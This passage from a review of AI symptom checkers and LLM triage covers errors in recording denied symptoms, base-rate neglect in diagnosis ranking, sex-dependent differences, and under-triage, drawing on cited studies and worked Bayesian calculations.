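*NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes such a chain, built to help clinicians in places with few specialists. A language model sorts the findings in a case into present and denied. The program then matches each finding to a term in a standard medical vocabulary, picking the term closest in meaning if it finds no literal match. In tests on 750 published case reports, Singh found 26 cases in which this step turned a denied symptom into a positive finding. "Denied: pain" became insensitivity to pain, a rare disorder. A denial of coughing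 up blood became coughing up blood. "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance, an inherited inability to process fruit sugar. The language model had correctly labelled the pain and the blood as denied, but closeness in meaning does not reliably separate a symptom from its absence, because both concern the same subject.

Singh also gives an example of a program recording symptoms as absent when the case report had not mentioned them. The patient was a 64-year-old woman with sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. The program listed seven symptoms as absent, including cough, fever, chest pain and weight loss, but the case report had listed only one of them, palpitations, as absent. The language model had inferred the other six absences while tidying up the text.

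Those six invented denials changed the result because the program scores each disease by a simple count. It codes every symptom as +1 if present, −1 if denied and 0 if unrecorded, and does the same for the symptoms expected in the disease. The score is then

score = (matches − contradictions) / number of symptoms in the disease's profile

Sarcoidosis scored −0.024, which put it last in this ranking. When a researcher removed the six false denials, the score rose to 0.073. Adding an enlarged spleen, which a scan had implied, raised it further to 0.098 and put sarcoidosis first. In the odds example above, six false denials with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 each would have cut the odds to one sixty-fourth of their original value.

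The language model's own differential had ranked sarcoidosis first from the start, so the false denials caused errors only in the part of the system that counted them. The more systematically a system uses denials, the more important it is to record them accurately. The tests used a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, and no clinicians or patients tried the system, so the 26 cases don't show how often larger systems make this mistake.

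Denials can also be lost at the lookup step. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, argues that programs detect denials well in clinical notes but that the systems that search those notes often drop the label marking a condition as denied, so "patient denies" and "patient has" look alike. Some standard formats make this more likely. OMOP, a widely used format for health data, leaves denied conditions out of its main table of conditions, so a denied condition looks the same there as one that nobody asked about. This could also affect symptom checkers as they begin to draw on linked medical records.

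Stinard wrote 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients and tested what happened when the search system kept a label on every fact showing its time and assertion status (such as present or absent). With Claude Opus 4.6 writing the answers, accuracy rose by 22.7 percentage points on questions about negation, but fell by 30 points on questions about past conditions and by 45 on questions about the order of events. Overall accuracy went from 50% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. One cause of the errors was outdated labels. In one example, the system still labeled gallstones from an earlier hospital stay as present, although they had since resolved.

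Overall accuracy improved only when the system also chose which facts to retrieve based on the type of question, for example by looking for resolved conditions when the question was about the past. Two outside physicians both accepted 46% of this version's answers, compared with 24% for the language model alone. This gap overstates the system's benefit, because the model alone had no access to the patient's records. The system scored about 9 points higher on an automatic measure than an ordinary search of the same records. Stinard founded a company that may use the technology.

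A check of this test found that more than half of its automatically written reference answers were defective, mostly because the labelling program treated "history of" heart failure as meaning that the condition was over. Clinicians use the phrase for a chronic condition that the patient still has. In eight other items, the reference answer attributed a relative's disease to the patient. A test of negation can therefore contain the same errors it is meant to catch, and a model's correct answer can be marked wrong.

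### Denials in notes written by a language model

A model can also change a denial when it summarises a conversation. The best count so far comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.5%) contained something the transcript didn't support. In 56 of those (29%), the error was a negation that contradicted what someone had said in the consultation, or about one for every eight notes.

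Asgari and colleagues call these the most concerning of the unsupported statements, because a later reader who hasn't heard the conversation can't tell which version is true. Of all 191 unsupported statements, 44% were major, meaning they could have changed the diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, compared with 17% of the facts left out of the notes. In one major error, the patient had reported feeling tired and hot, but the note recorded "no other significant symptoms". In a minor one, the consultation had covered only a stiff neck, but the note ruled out stiffness in the joints generally. Both are errors of scope, in which the note extended a denial to symptoms the patient had not denied. A blanket phrase like "no other symptoms" is especially risky because it denies any reported symptom that the model left out of the note.

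A clinician who was in the room can correct such a note. But when a symptom checker summarizes the conversation for its own later use, it is possible that no one will ever see the summary.

### Measuring whether a denial changes the diagnosis

*MedConsultBench* includes a measure of whether a model uses denials as well as recording them. Clinicians mark the negative findings in each case, such as "no chest pain" or "no weight loss", and the diagnoses that each should affect. A language model acting as judge then reads the tested model's explanation of its diagnoses. The score is

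negative evidence utilization = pairs used correctly / all relevant pairs

where a pair is one negative finding and one diagnosis it bears on. A pair counts as used correctly if the explanation mentions the finding and treats it as a reason to lower or rule out the diagnosis. Ignoring the finding earns nothing, and neither does citing it in support of a diagnosis it argues against.

MedConsultBench publishes no separate results for the use of negative findings, which is one of four equal parts of its combined reasoning score. The others are the use of positive findings, a plausible account of causes and timing, and suitable expression of uncertainty. Qwen3-32B scored 0.65, GPT-5.1 scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle denials, because a model that ignored every negative finding but was perfect on the other three parts would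 score 0.75, the same as GPT-5.1.

Even separate results would not show whether a denial affected the list of diagnoses, because the measure grades the explanation. A model can write that the absence of fever makes pneumonia less likely without moving pneumonia down the list. To find out, a tester has to change the denial and see whether the list changes.

### Keeping the record straight

The obvious remedy for lost and invented denials is a structured record that marks each symptom as present, absent or unknown, starting with unknown. Singh codes these as +1, −1 and 0. This didn't prevent the error in the sarcoidosis case, because the language model filled in the record and could write "absent" without evidence. A stricter system would accept "absent" only with the words in which the patient denied the symptom. Six of the seven denials in that case would have failed this check. The record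 also needs room for past symptoms, relatives' illnesses and qualifiers such as "only on the stairs", or it will reduce these answers to yes or no.

The experiments by Asgari and colleagues give this idea some support. One revised prompt told GPT-4 to include all important negations and to write "unknown" for the status of any problem the transcript didn't mention. Across 25 notes, major unsupported statements fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The prompt changed in other ways at the same time, so these two instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

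Errors increased sharply when GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short separate facts and then wrote the note from those. Compared with the earlier prompt, major unsupported statements rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. This is probably partly because a fact taken out of a conversation loses the words that qualify it. For example, "Short of breath: no" is wrong because it leaves out the qualification in the woman's answer. A structured record should therefore keep the patient's own words beside each entry so that the model can use them.

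Singh points out that a symptom correctly recorded as absent may be missing only because the illness is at an early stage. Shingles, for example, often causes pain days before the rash appears, so having no rash on the first day is weak evidence against it. The system can't judge what a missing symptom means without information about when the other symptoms began.

Reading the record back to the patient could catch errors that no program would detect. Before giving advice, the chatbot might write: "You get short of breath on the stairs but not when resting, and you have no fever. You haven't told me whether your legs are swollen. Is that right?" This would have given the woman a chance to correct the false denial and mention her calf. The chatbot has to ask for confirmation, because she did not correct the mistake when the chatbot merely stated it.

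The system should also generate this summary from the stored record. If the model writes it from the conversation instead, the summary may be right while the record used for the ranking is wrong. People may skim a long list and agree to it, so it makes sense to read back mainly the denials that would make the advice less urgent. None of the studies described here tested whether patients notice mistakes in such a summary.

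### Test cases that differ in one denial

Very little published evidence shows how often live symptom checkers misread denials. The studies above used general-knowledge questions, hospital records, published case reports and consultations led by doctors. A company that runs a symptom checker could measure the rate directly by having clinicians compare a sample of real conversations with what the system recorded. Outside researchers without such data can still test the system with pairs of cases that are identical except for one denial.

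Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, show how to build such pairs, though on general topics. They took statements that were true or false according to a reference text and had GPT-4o reverse each one by adding a single "not". Automatic checks and balancing cut the 6,257 pairs to 1,950, and the researchers read all of these and corrected some by hand. Models then had to judge whether each statement was accurate. Three small, older models did worse on the negated versions in 17 of 18 comparisons. Llama 3 8B, for instance, fell from 78% correct to 45% on statements from dialogues. Since the two versions differ by a single negation, the topic or missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop.

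A medical version of this test would also need physicians to decide beforehand which diagnoses each denial should make less likely, and by roughly how much, because some denials should change almost nothing. The test would be more informative with a third version of each case that doesn't mention the symptom at all. With the numbers from the odds example, the system should give the condition a probability of about 25% when the patient reports the symptom, 10% when the patient doesn't mention it, and 5% when the patient denies it. A system that treats an unmentioned symptom as absent would give about 5% in both of the last two cases. One that detects the denial but doesn't use it would give 10% in both, and one that mistakes the denial for a report of the symptom would give 25% when the patient denies it. If the system gives only a ranked list, testers can check whether the condition moves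 up or down. They should run each version several times, because the answers can vary.

Each form of denial needs its own test cases. A system may interpret "I'm not short of breath" correctly but misread "not really, only on the stairs", and a test with only plain denials would not reveal that error.

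## Why are possible diagnoses ranked in the wrong order?

A checker can have a complete and accurate record of the symptoms and still put the possible diagnoses in the wrong order. The correct order depends on how common each condition is among people like the patient and on how well the condition fits the findings. "Fit" here means the probability that someone with the condition would have these findings. Bayes' rule combines the two:

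probability of a condition = (how common × fit) / sum of (how common × fit) over all the conditions

Suppose that a patient's symptoms can come from only three conditions, with invented numbers.

| Condition | How common (weight) | Fit | Product | Probability | Probability from fit alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 77% | 8% |
| B | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 15% | 17% |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8% | 75% |

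Most people with these symptoms have condition A, because it is much more common than condition C. But C fits the symptoms better, since nine in ten people with C have them. A checker that ranks conditions only by how well they fit the symptoms puts C above A.

The weights depend on who is asking. If the weights in an emergency department were 60, 20 and 20, C would come first, at 64%. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) point out in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* that the medical literature mostly describes people who have already gone to a clinic or hospital, and that no comparable data exist on people who consult symptom checkers. A checker could therefore start from the wrong weights even if it did this calculation perfectly.

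### Base rates ignored or overused

A symptom checker can rank diagnoses in the wrong order if it neglects base rates, meaning how common each condition is in the population. *Medical student syndrome* attributes base-rate neglect to judging a diagnosis by how closely the symptoms resemble a typical case. Physicians make this mistake too. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a Bayesian problem about breast cancer wrong. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. However, GPT-4 is an old model and was tested on general reasoning problems, and direct tests on symptom checkers are lacking.

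A language model may still rank diagnoses in the wrong order because it learns mainly from text, and people write about rare diseases far more often than they get them. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* also notes that the probability a model gives to the next word is not the probability that a patient has the disease. Exams may not reveal this difference. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often they occur alongside a case's clinical terms in two large text collections. The program could match a language model on exam-style questions.

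A model can also give too much weight to how common a disease is. In *MoBayes* (2026), GPT-5.4 working alone did much worse on the rarest third of 49 diseases than on the others. This is weaker evidence of that error than it looks, because a perfect ranker would also do worse on rare diseases. In the example above, a perfect ranker would put C last even for the patients who have C.

*MedEinst* (2026) offers a better test that uses pairs of cases. One case is a typical presentation of a disease. The other looks much the same but contains a finding that points to a different disease. A model fails if it diagnoses the typical case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the other, so ignorance of the first disease can't explain the failure.

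### Settling on a diagnosis too early

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured early closure by giving models 1,050 published case reports one finding at a time. After each finding, the model had to either wait or make a final choice from ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point where the evidence first singled out the right diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. An answer before that point counted as early, even if it was correct.

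The nine models tested came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, answered early in 99% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 25%. Seven models were also tested in a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before replying. Early answers rose in all seven, to between 94% and nearly 100% of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. Models that had not yet answered when the evidence became sufficient gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70–86%. When the researchers made models that had answered early wait until that point, accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. A working symptom checker couldn't use this method, because the method requires knowing the correct diagnosis in advance. The case reports also include examinations and test results,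 which a symptom checker usually lacks. It may never have sufficient evidence, so it has to keep several diagnoses open when it gives advice.

Rearranging the findings that came before the sufficient point also changed the outcome in 29–53% of cases, counting a switch between answering and never answering as a change. Part of this effect comes from timing, since a model that answers after three findings will answer differently if the first three are different.

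This sensitivity matters in a conversation because patients choose what to mention first. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with more than one illness. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 interviewed patients with two equally severe conditions and identified the one causing the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other. It found the second condition in 51% of cases when the opening symptoms fitted both, compared with 37% when they didn't. Making it continue for up to 20 questions didn't help much. For patients with two conditions, its list then included an average of 1.3 of them, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

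*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a much lower rate, with reasoning errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were stopping the search too soon, premature closure and anchoring. The count covers only errors visible in a model's written reasoning, so it may miss cases where a model settles on a diagnosis too early but writes a sensible argument for it.

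### What the patient suggests, and how

The woman with the blood clot began with "I think I've pulled a muscle in my side." Her guess is probably only weak evidence of a pulled muscle, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because someone who has a pulmonary embolism but has never heard of one may well blame a muscle too.

No study described here isolates how a patient's guess affects the ranking. In the closest experiment, on 318 cases, Feng and colleagues added a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in either a weak or a strong version. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 27 points more than the weak one, and some of its influence remained after all the genuine evidence had arrived. A clinical finding deserves more weight than a patient's guess, so the size of this effect doesn't apply to guesses. Its persistence is still worrying, because a guess usually comes in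 the first message.

Text that adds no medical information can still change a model's response. Feng and colleagues compared two versions of a case, one with a repeated finding added and the other with a medically irrelevant passage added. The model's next response differed between them in 6–34% of comparisons. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports that the language of the conversation can also affect a model's diagnoses.

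### Stated sex and race

A patient's sex can legitimately change a ranking because some conditions are more common in one sex, which makes unfair differences harder to identify. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three smaller commercial models the same account of two weeks of headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the stated age and sex varied, and each model answered each version 30 times. These symptoms suggest raised pressure around the brain. Possible causes include a tumour and idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a condition with no identifiable cause that is five to nine times as common in women as in men.

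Idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) is more common in young women than in young men, so by Bayes' rule it should rank higher for a 25-year-old woman than for a man of the same age. That doesn't justify leaving a tumour off the woman's list, but GPT-5.4-mini named a mass or tumour in its diagnosis for 33% of the men and none of the women. It sent 67% of the men to an emergency department, compared with 7% of the women. IIH can itself cause permanent loss of sight, so Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent assessment whichever cause is more likely.

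The models' diagnoses don't fully explain their advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) in 87% of the 38-year-old women but advised all of them to go to an emergency department. All three models gave men and women the same advice at age 65, when IIH is rare. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, required the models to answer without asking follow-up questions, and didn't compare their replies with clinicians' judgments.

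Khan and Paasche-Orlow studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. In March 2026 they entered four written cases into Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI, each once as a man in his forties and once as a woman. Two of the cases described acute coronary syndrome, one with chest pressure and one without. Only Docus AI appears to use a language model to generate its results.

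The differences did not consistently favor the man or the woman. When the symptoms included chest pressure, Isabel ranked heart attack first for the man and third for the woman, but without chest pressure those rankings were reversed. In the case without chest pressure, Docus AI rated acute coronary syndrome "High" for the man and "Moderate" for the woman. Its output described such atypical symptoms as occurring "especially in males" for the man and "especially in women" for the woman. At least one of these explanations must be wrong, and neither accounts for the different ratings. On a case of pulmonary embolism, however, Docus AI ranked the correct diagnosis first for the woman and second for the man.

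Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each version only once, always with the man first, so some of the Docus AI differences may be due to chance. They therefore present their results as hypotheses, not as proof of systematic bias against women.

Neither Wong nor Khan and Paasche-Orlow varied the patient's race. The evidence on race is older and comes from a 2024 study, cited by Wong, in which GPT-4 reproduced both racial and gender biases in healthcare recommendations.

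### Why final diagnoses look so much better than early lists

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in stages and asked about the differential (the list of possible diagnoses), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Each model went through every case three times, for 16,254 responses in all. The models often failed more than 80% of the differential questions. Yet all of them got over 90% of final diagnoses right, according to Mass General Brigham's announcement.

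Models do worse on the early question partly because it is harder. It requires them to name every condition that is still plausible. By the final diagnosis, examination findings and laboratory results have ruled out most alternatives, and the model has to recognize the disease that remains. A symptom checker's task is closer to the early question, since patients rarely arrive with a complete set of results.

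The scoring widens the gap between failure rates on differential and final diagnosis questions. The model had to select every answer that applied, and a response counted as a failure unless it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. Suppose that a model judges any single option correctly 85% of the time. If its judgments are independent, it gets all ten options right on a ten-option differential question in 0.85¹⁰ of cases, or about 20%, so it fails about 80% of these questions. The same model fails 15% of the time on a final diagnosis that comes down to one judgment.

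Rao and colleagues also report accuracy per question. Accuracy was 13 points higher for final diagnoses than for questions about which tests to order, and 8 points lower for differentials, a gap of 21 points between final diagnoses and differentials. The failure rates differ by about 70 points, which is hard to reconcile with that gap unless the accuracy figures include partial credit. The models were worse at early differentials, but the failure rates greatly exaggerate the difference.

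Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto a single answer. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model also fails by selecting one condition too many. Kesmen and colleagues found this second error often, even in patients with a single illness. With the full record, GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right answer for only 30% of those patients in one of their two sets of cases. Across all patients in that set, it scored 0.11 when only an exact match counted, but 0.46 on a measure that gives partial credit:

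partial credit = correct diagnoses named / all diagnoses that are either correct or named

An extra diagnosis may cause needless worry, whereas a missing one can hide an emergency. All-or-nothing scoring treats them alike.

The study's summary score needs similar care because its formula widens the differences between models. The study plots a model's accuracy on five types of question along five axes, and the score is the area of the resulting shape as a share of the maximum. A model with the same accuracy on all five axes gets the square of that accuracy, so 0.81 becomes 0.66 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and the area score from about 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring alone would produce most of this wider spread, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign of differences that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. The two scores also put the models in nearly the same order.

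The study found no consistent difference between male and female patients. It compared different cases rather than changing the patient's sex within the same case, so this finding doesn't contradict Wong's result. The models date from 2025 or earlier, were run with optional reasoning settings switched off, and may have been trained on the published cases. The questions covered which conditions belonged on the list, not their order, so the study provides no direct evidence about ranking.

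### Measures that disagree

Top-5 accuracy, which Breda and colleagues used in their Fitbit trial, treats first and fifth place alike. Mean reciprocal rank instead gives credit according to position:

mean reciprocal rank = average over all cases of (1 / position of the correct diagnosis)

The correct diagnosis scores 1 if it is listed first, 0.5 if second, 0.2 if fifth and 0 if it is missing. A fourth measure is whether the list includes the dangerous conditions that could explain the symptoms, even if the patient turns out not to have them.

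Ada's results for the woman with acute coronary syndrome but no chest pressure show how far the measures can diverge. Her list began with hyperventilation syndrome, followed by pulmonary embolism, acute respiratory failure, a stress reaction and heart attack. Counting heart attack as the correct answer gives these scores:

| Measure | Score for her list |
| --- | --- |
| Top-1 | Wrong |
| Top-5 | Correct |
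| Reciprocal rank | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Heart attack and embolism both listed | Yes |

Heart attack ranked third for the man with the same symptoms, giving a reciprocal rank of 0.33. The other three measures were the same as for the woman. A tester using only top-5 accuracy would have missed the difference between the two patients' results.

Mean reciprocal rank can also hide differences. A checker that always ranks the correct diagnosis second scores 0.5, but so does a far more dangerous one that ranks it first in half of cases and omits it in the rest. The fourth measure would detect those omissions if the omitted conditions were dangerous, but long lists can inflate it. In the panic attack case, Isabel returned 22 possibilities, with panic attack eighteenth for both patients. Heart attack was fifth on the man's list and seventh on the woman's, so only his would pass if testers looked at just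 the first five.

The choice of test cases affects all of these measures. On a test with one patient for each of conditions A, B and C, the correct ranking and its reverse would both have a top-1 accuracy of one in three. Among real patients with these symptoms, the top diagnosis would be right 77% of the time with the correct ranking and 8% with the reversed one. Test sets full of rare diseases can therefore reward models that neglect base rates.

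None of the four measures shows whether a model revises its assessment by the right amount when it receives new evidence. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) proposes grading this from 1 to 5. A model scores 1 if it ignores important new evidence, and 3 if it revises its assessment in the right direction but neglects base rates or the strength of the evidence.

### Remedies

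Safety instructions like those of Handler and colleagues let the model decide whether to answer, but the largest reported gains come from taking that decision away from the model. Feng and colleagues built a system in which the model proposes a diagnosis and cites the findings that support it. Separate steps check those findings, using a reference collection prepared in advance to help distinguish similar diseases, and release the diagnosis only if the evidence supports it. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models. The system was tested on the same kind of cases as before, with ten diagnoses to choose from, whereas a patient's message includes no such list.

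Another approach, used in *MoBayes*, is to have a separate program calculate the probabilities from tables linking symptoms to diseases. With this program, the small model GPT-5.4-nano performed almost equally well on common and rare diseases, while the larger GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on the rare ones. The test used synthetic patients, which probably suits a program built on tables. Such a program also needs an accurate record of the symptoms, as the false denials in Singh's sarcoidosis case showed.

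*MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of possible diagnoses after each answer from the patient, and ends with a list of five diagnoses. The paper argues for this step because the model's confidence may not move in the right direction when an answer is only added to the case description. The system also smooths the probabilities so that one diagnosis doesn't dominate too soon.

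A simpler remedy is to state base rates as counts of people. Of 1,000 people with one of the three conditions in the first example, 900 have A, and 90 of those have the symptoms. Another 90 have B, of whom 18 have the symptoms, and 10 have C, of whom 9 have the symptoms. Comparing 90, 18 and 9 makes it easy to see that A should be ranked first, B second and C third. *CogBias* cites evidence that such wording reduces base-rate neglect in both people and language models. This remedy still requires real counts, which a company that runs a symptom checker could collect by asking its users some weeks later what their diagnosis turned out to be.

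## Why can the urgency advice be wrong when the diagnosis is right?

A correctly ranked list of diagnoses shows what the patient most likely has, but what they should do also depends on how bad it would be if that diagnosis were wrong. Someone whose chest pain is probably from a pulled muscle may still need to go to hospital that day because of a small chance that the cause is something worse.

### The urgency threshold

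Let p be the probability that the patient has a condition that needs emergency care, C the cost of a needless visit and M the cost of a missed emergency. The costs can include harm to health, money, lost time and worry. Sending the patient to hospital costs C if there is no emergency, and keeping them at home costs M if there is one. On average:

expected cost of sending = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of not sending = p × M

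Sending is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

If missing a serious illness is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, the symptom checker should advise a visit when the probability of that illness is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. Pauker and Kassirer worked out thresholds of this kind for medical tests and treatments in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

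A condition ranked fifth can determine the urgency advice. Suppose a symptom checker lists a pulled muscle at 55%, inflamed rib cartilage at 20%, a chesty cold at 11%, heartburn at 10% and a pulmonary embolism at 4%. If a 2% chance of embolism is enough to justify a trip to hospital, this patient should go. Several dangerous conditions at 1% each can also justify the trip, because the decision depends on their total probability.

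Expressed as odds, the threshold is C/M, here 1 to 50. That happens to equal the made-up starting odds of an embolism for the woman with the knee operation. When the chatbot mistook "only on the stairs" for a no, it halved her odds, which put her below the threshold. Either the operation or the swollen calf would have put her back above it.

Urgency depends on how much harm a delay would cause, which can be small even for a deadly disease. A slow-growing cancer may kill, but waiting three days for an appointment usually changes little. A checker that treats every frightening diagnosis as an emergency can therefore identify the cancer correctly and still give the wrong urgency advice.

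Medical facts alone don't determine the ratio of M to C. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, scores answers under several sets of penalties. One set, for places with plenty of hospital capacity, gives a penalty of 50 for treating an emergency patient locally and a small one for a needless referral. Another, for places where hospitals are nearly full, gives a penalty of 8 for urgently referring someone who could have been treated locally.

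A chatbot has a threshold for recommending emergency care even if nobody chose one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers showed how much worse each model in effect considered a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral. All six treated the missed emergency as worse, but how much worse varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning a model did before answering.

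The same models were good at identifying higher-risk patients. On cases with a clear answer, they gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95–99% of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of the under-triage reported for ChatGPT Health to its threshold for advising emergency care. Lowering the threshold may be enough when a model recognizes an emergency but still advises waiting, though it needs better medical reasoning if it can't recognize the emergency.

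### Danger recognized, advice too mild

A chatbot can recognize that a patient is getting worse but let reassuring signs lower the urgency of its advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by advising assessment within 24–48 hours. Their explanations often acknowledged a severe decline, then justified the delay by noting that the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. The chatbots gave these pertinent negatives too much weight, since a person can be in immediate danger without either suicidal intent or violence.

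*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error by Claude Opus 4.8. A 58-year-old with diabetes has numbness and swelling between the genitals and the anus, a low fever, and no improvement with a cream. This could be early Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue and needs urgent surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and advised a clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It advised going to the emergency department only for a temperature above 38.5 °C, spreading swelling or substantial pain. But a numb patient may not feel much pain, so a lack of pain is not a good reason to wait.

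In other cases, the response identifies the danger but the recommended care isn't urgent enough. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a message from a patient with heart disease who sometimes gets chest tightness and wonders whether it is anxiety. The model's reply described the symptoms as "very consistent with anxiety", mentioned the heart disease, and recommended emergency care only under certain conditions. Clinicians marked this as a triage mistake. The patient hadn't said whether the tightness was new or happening at that moment, which a follow-up question could have established.

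*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found the most extreme gap. The audit combined 30 Japanese symptom descriptions with 60 invented people and fixed 24 pairs at each of the mild, intermediate and urgent levels. The model, gpt-4o-mini, had to choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. It also filled in separate fields for how soon to act and what to do if the symptoms got worse.

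Of the 3,342 valid outputs, 1,422 concerned urgent cases, and 99.7–100% of these recommended too mild an action, depending on the settings. Self-care was the most common recommendation for a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, swollen lips with throat discomfort, and bleeding that was hard to stop. Many of the urgent outputs also recommended acting immediately, so the combined advice was in effect to start self-care at home at once.

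These figures are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would fail, because the model is small and old, there were only six urgent scenarios, and no panel of clinicians set the reference standard. The prompts also told the model to behave like a layperson and avoid medical advice, so it may partly have been predicting what an ordinary person would do. The perfect scores on the milder cases mean little because anything from waiting to a clinic visit counted as acceptable, which made under-triage impossible. The audit does show that a grader who looks for urgent wording could pass an answer whose main instruction is unsafe.

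### The same case, asked differently

Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, tested whether the intended reader changes the advice. They wrote 80 cases, 24 of them with red flags such as signs of a joint infection or a lost blood supply. GPT-5.2 Instant answered each case three times, each time for a different reader (the patient, a general physician or an orthopaedic specialist). Two surgeons rated the 240 responses without being told which prompt had produced them.

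| Framing | Red-flag cases under-triaged |
| --- | --- |
| For the patient | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| For a general physician | 6 of 24 (25.0%) |
| For a specialist | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

The model did worst in the setting where no clinician would catch the mistake, even though the medical facts were identical. This may be because a request for patient-friendly language also invites a comforting tone. The surgeons counted a response as under-triage if it contained reassurance likely to cause delay, even if it also used the word "urgent".

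The numbers are small, and the difference between patient and physician framing could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the specialist framing improved the model's judgment or just lowered its threshold for advising urgent care. Over-triage was rare, at 3 of 56 non-urgent cases, but Gökmen and colleagues don't break that figure down by framing. If most of the false alarms came from the specialist prompt, some of its added safety came from a lower threshold, which would also lead to needless visits.

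They also compared 20 pairs of cases that differed in one fact, such as a fever, a history of cancer or the use of blood thinners. In 6 pairs the advice didn't change as it should have, mostly because the model failed to raise the urgency after a red flag appeared. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models also change their recommendations when the patient's text varies in medically irrelevant ways.

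### Recent models on respiratory and urological cases

Two comparisons from late 2026 show how newer models' errors divide between under-triage and over-triage. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions in July 2026 for *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. A third of the questions described emergencies, a third called for care within three days, and a third were routine. Each chatbot answered every question twice, giving 900 responses, but the triage figures come from the first round. Cai and colleagues gave six models 50 urological cases in Chinese, half of them emergencies. Each model answered every case three times, which also gave 900 responses.

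| Model | Emergencies under-triaged | All cases under-triaged | All cases over-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Respiratory** | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22.0% | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| **Urology** | | | |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Ant Afu | 0% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
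| Kimi 3.0 | 1.3% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

The study's under-triage figures for respiratory emergencies are probably too low. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice in 42 of the 50 emergencies. Nothing is more urgent than emergency care, so the other eight answers must have been too mild or lacked a recommendation. Only two of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to all 150 questions lacked a recommendation. If the 42 is right, at least six emergencies (12%) were therefore under-triaged, but the study reports only four. The same reasoning gives at least 22% for Gemini and 26% for Grok.

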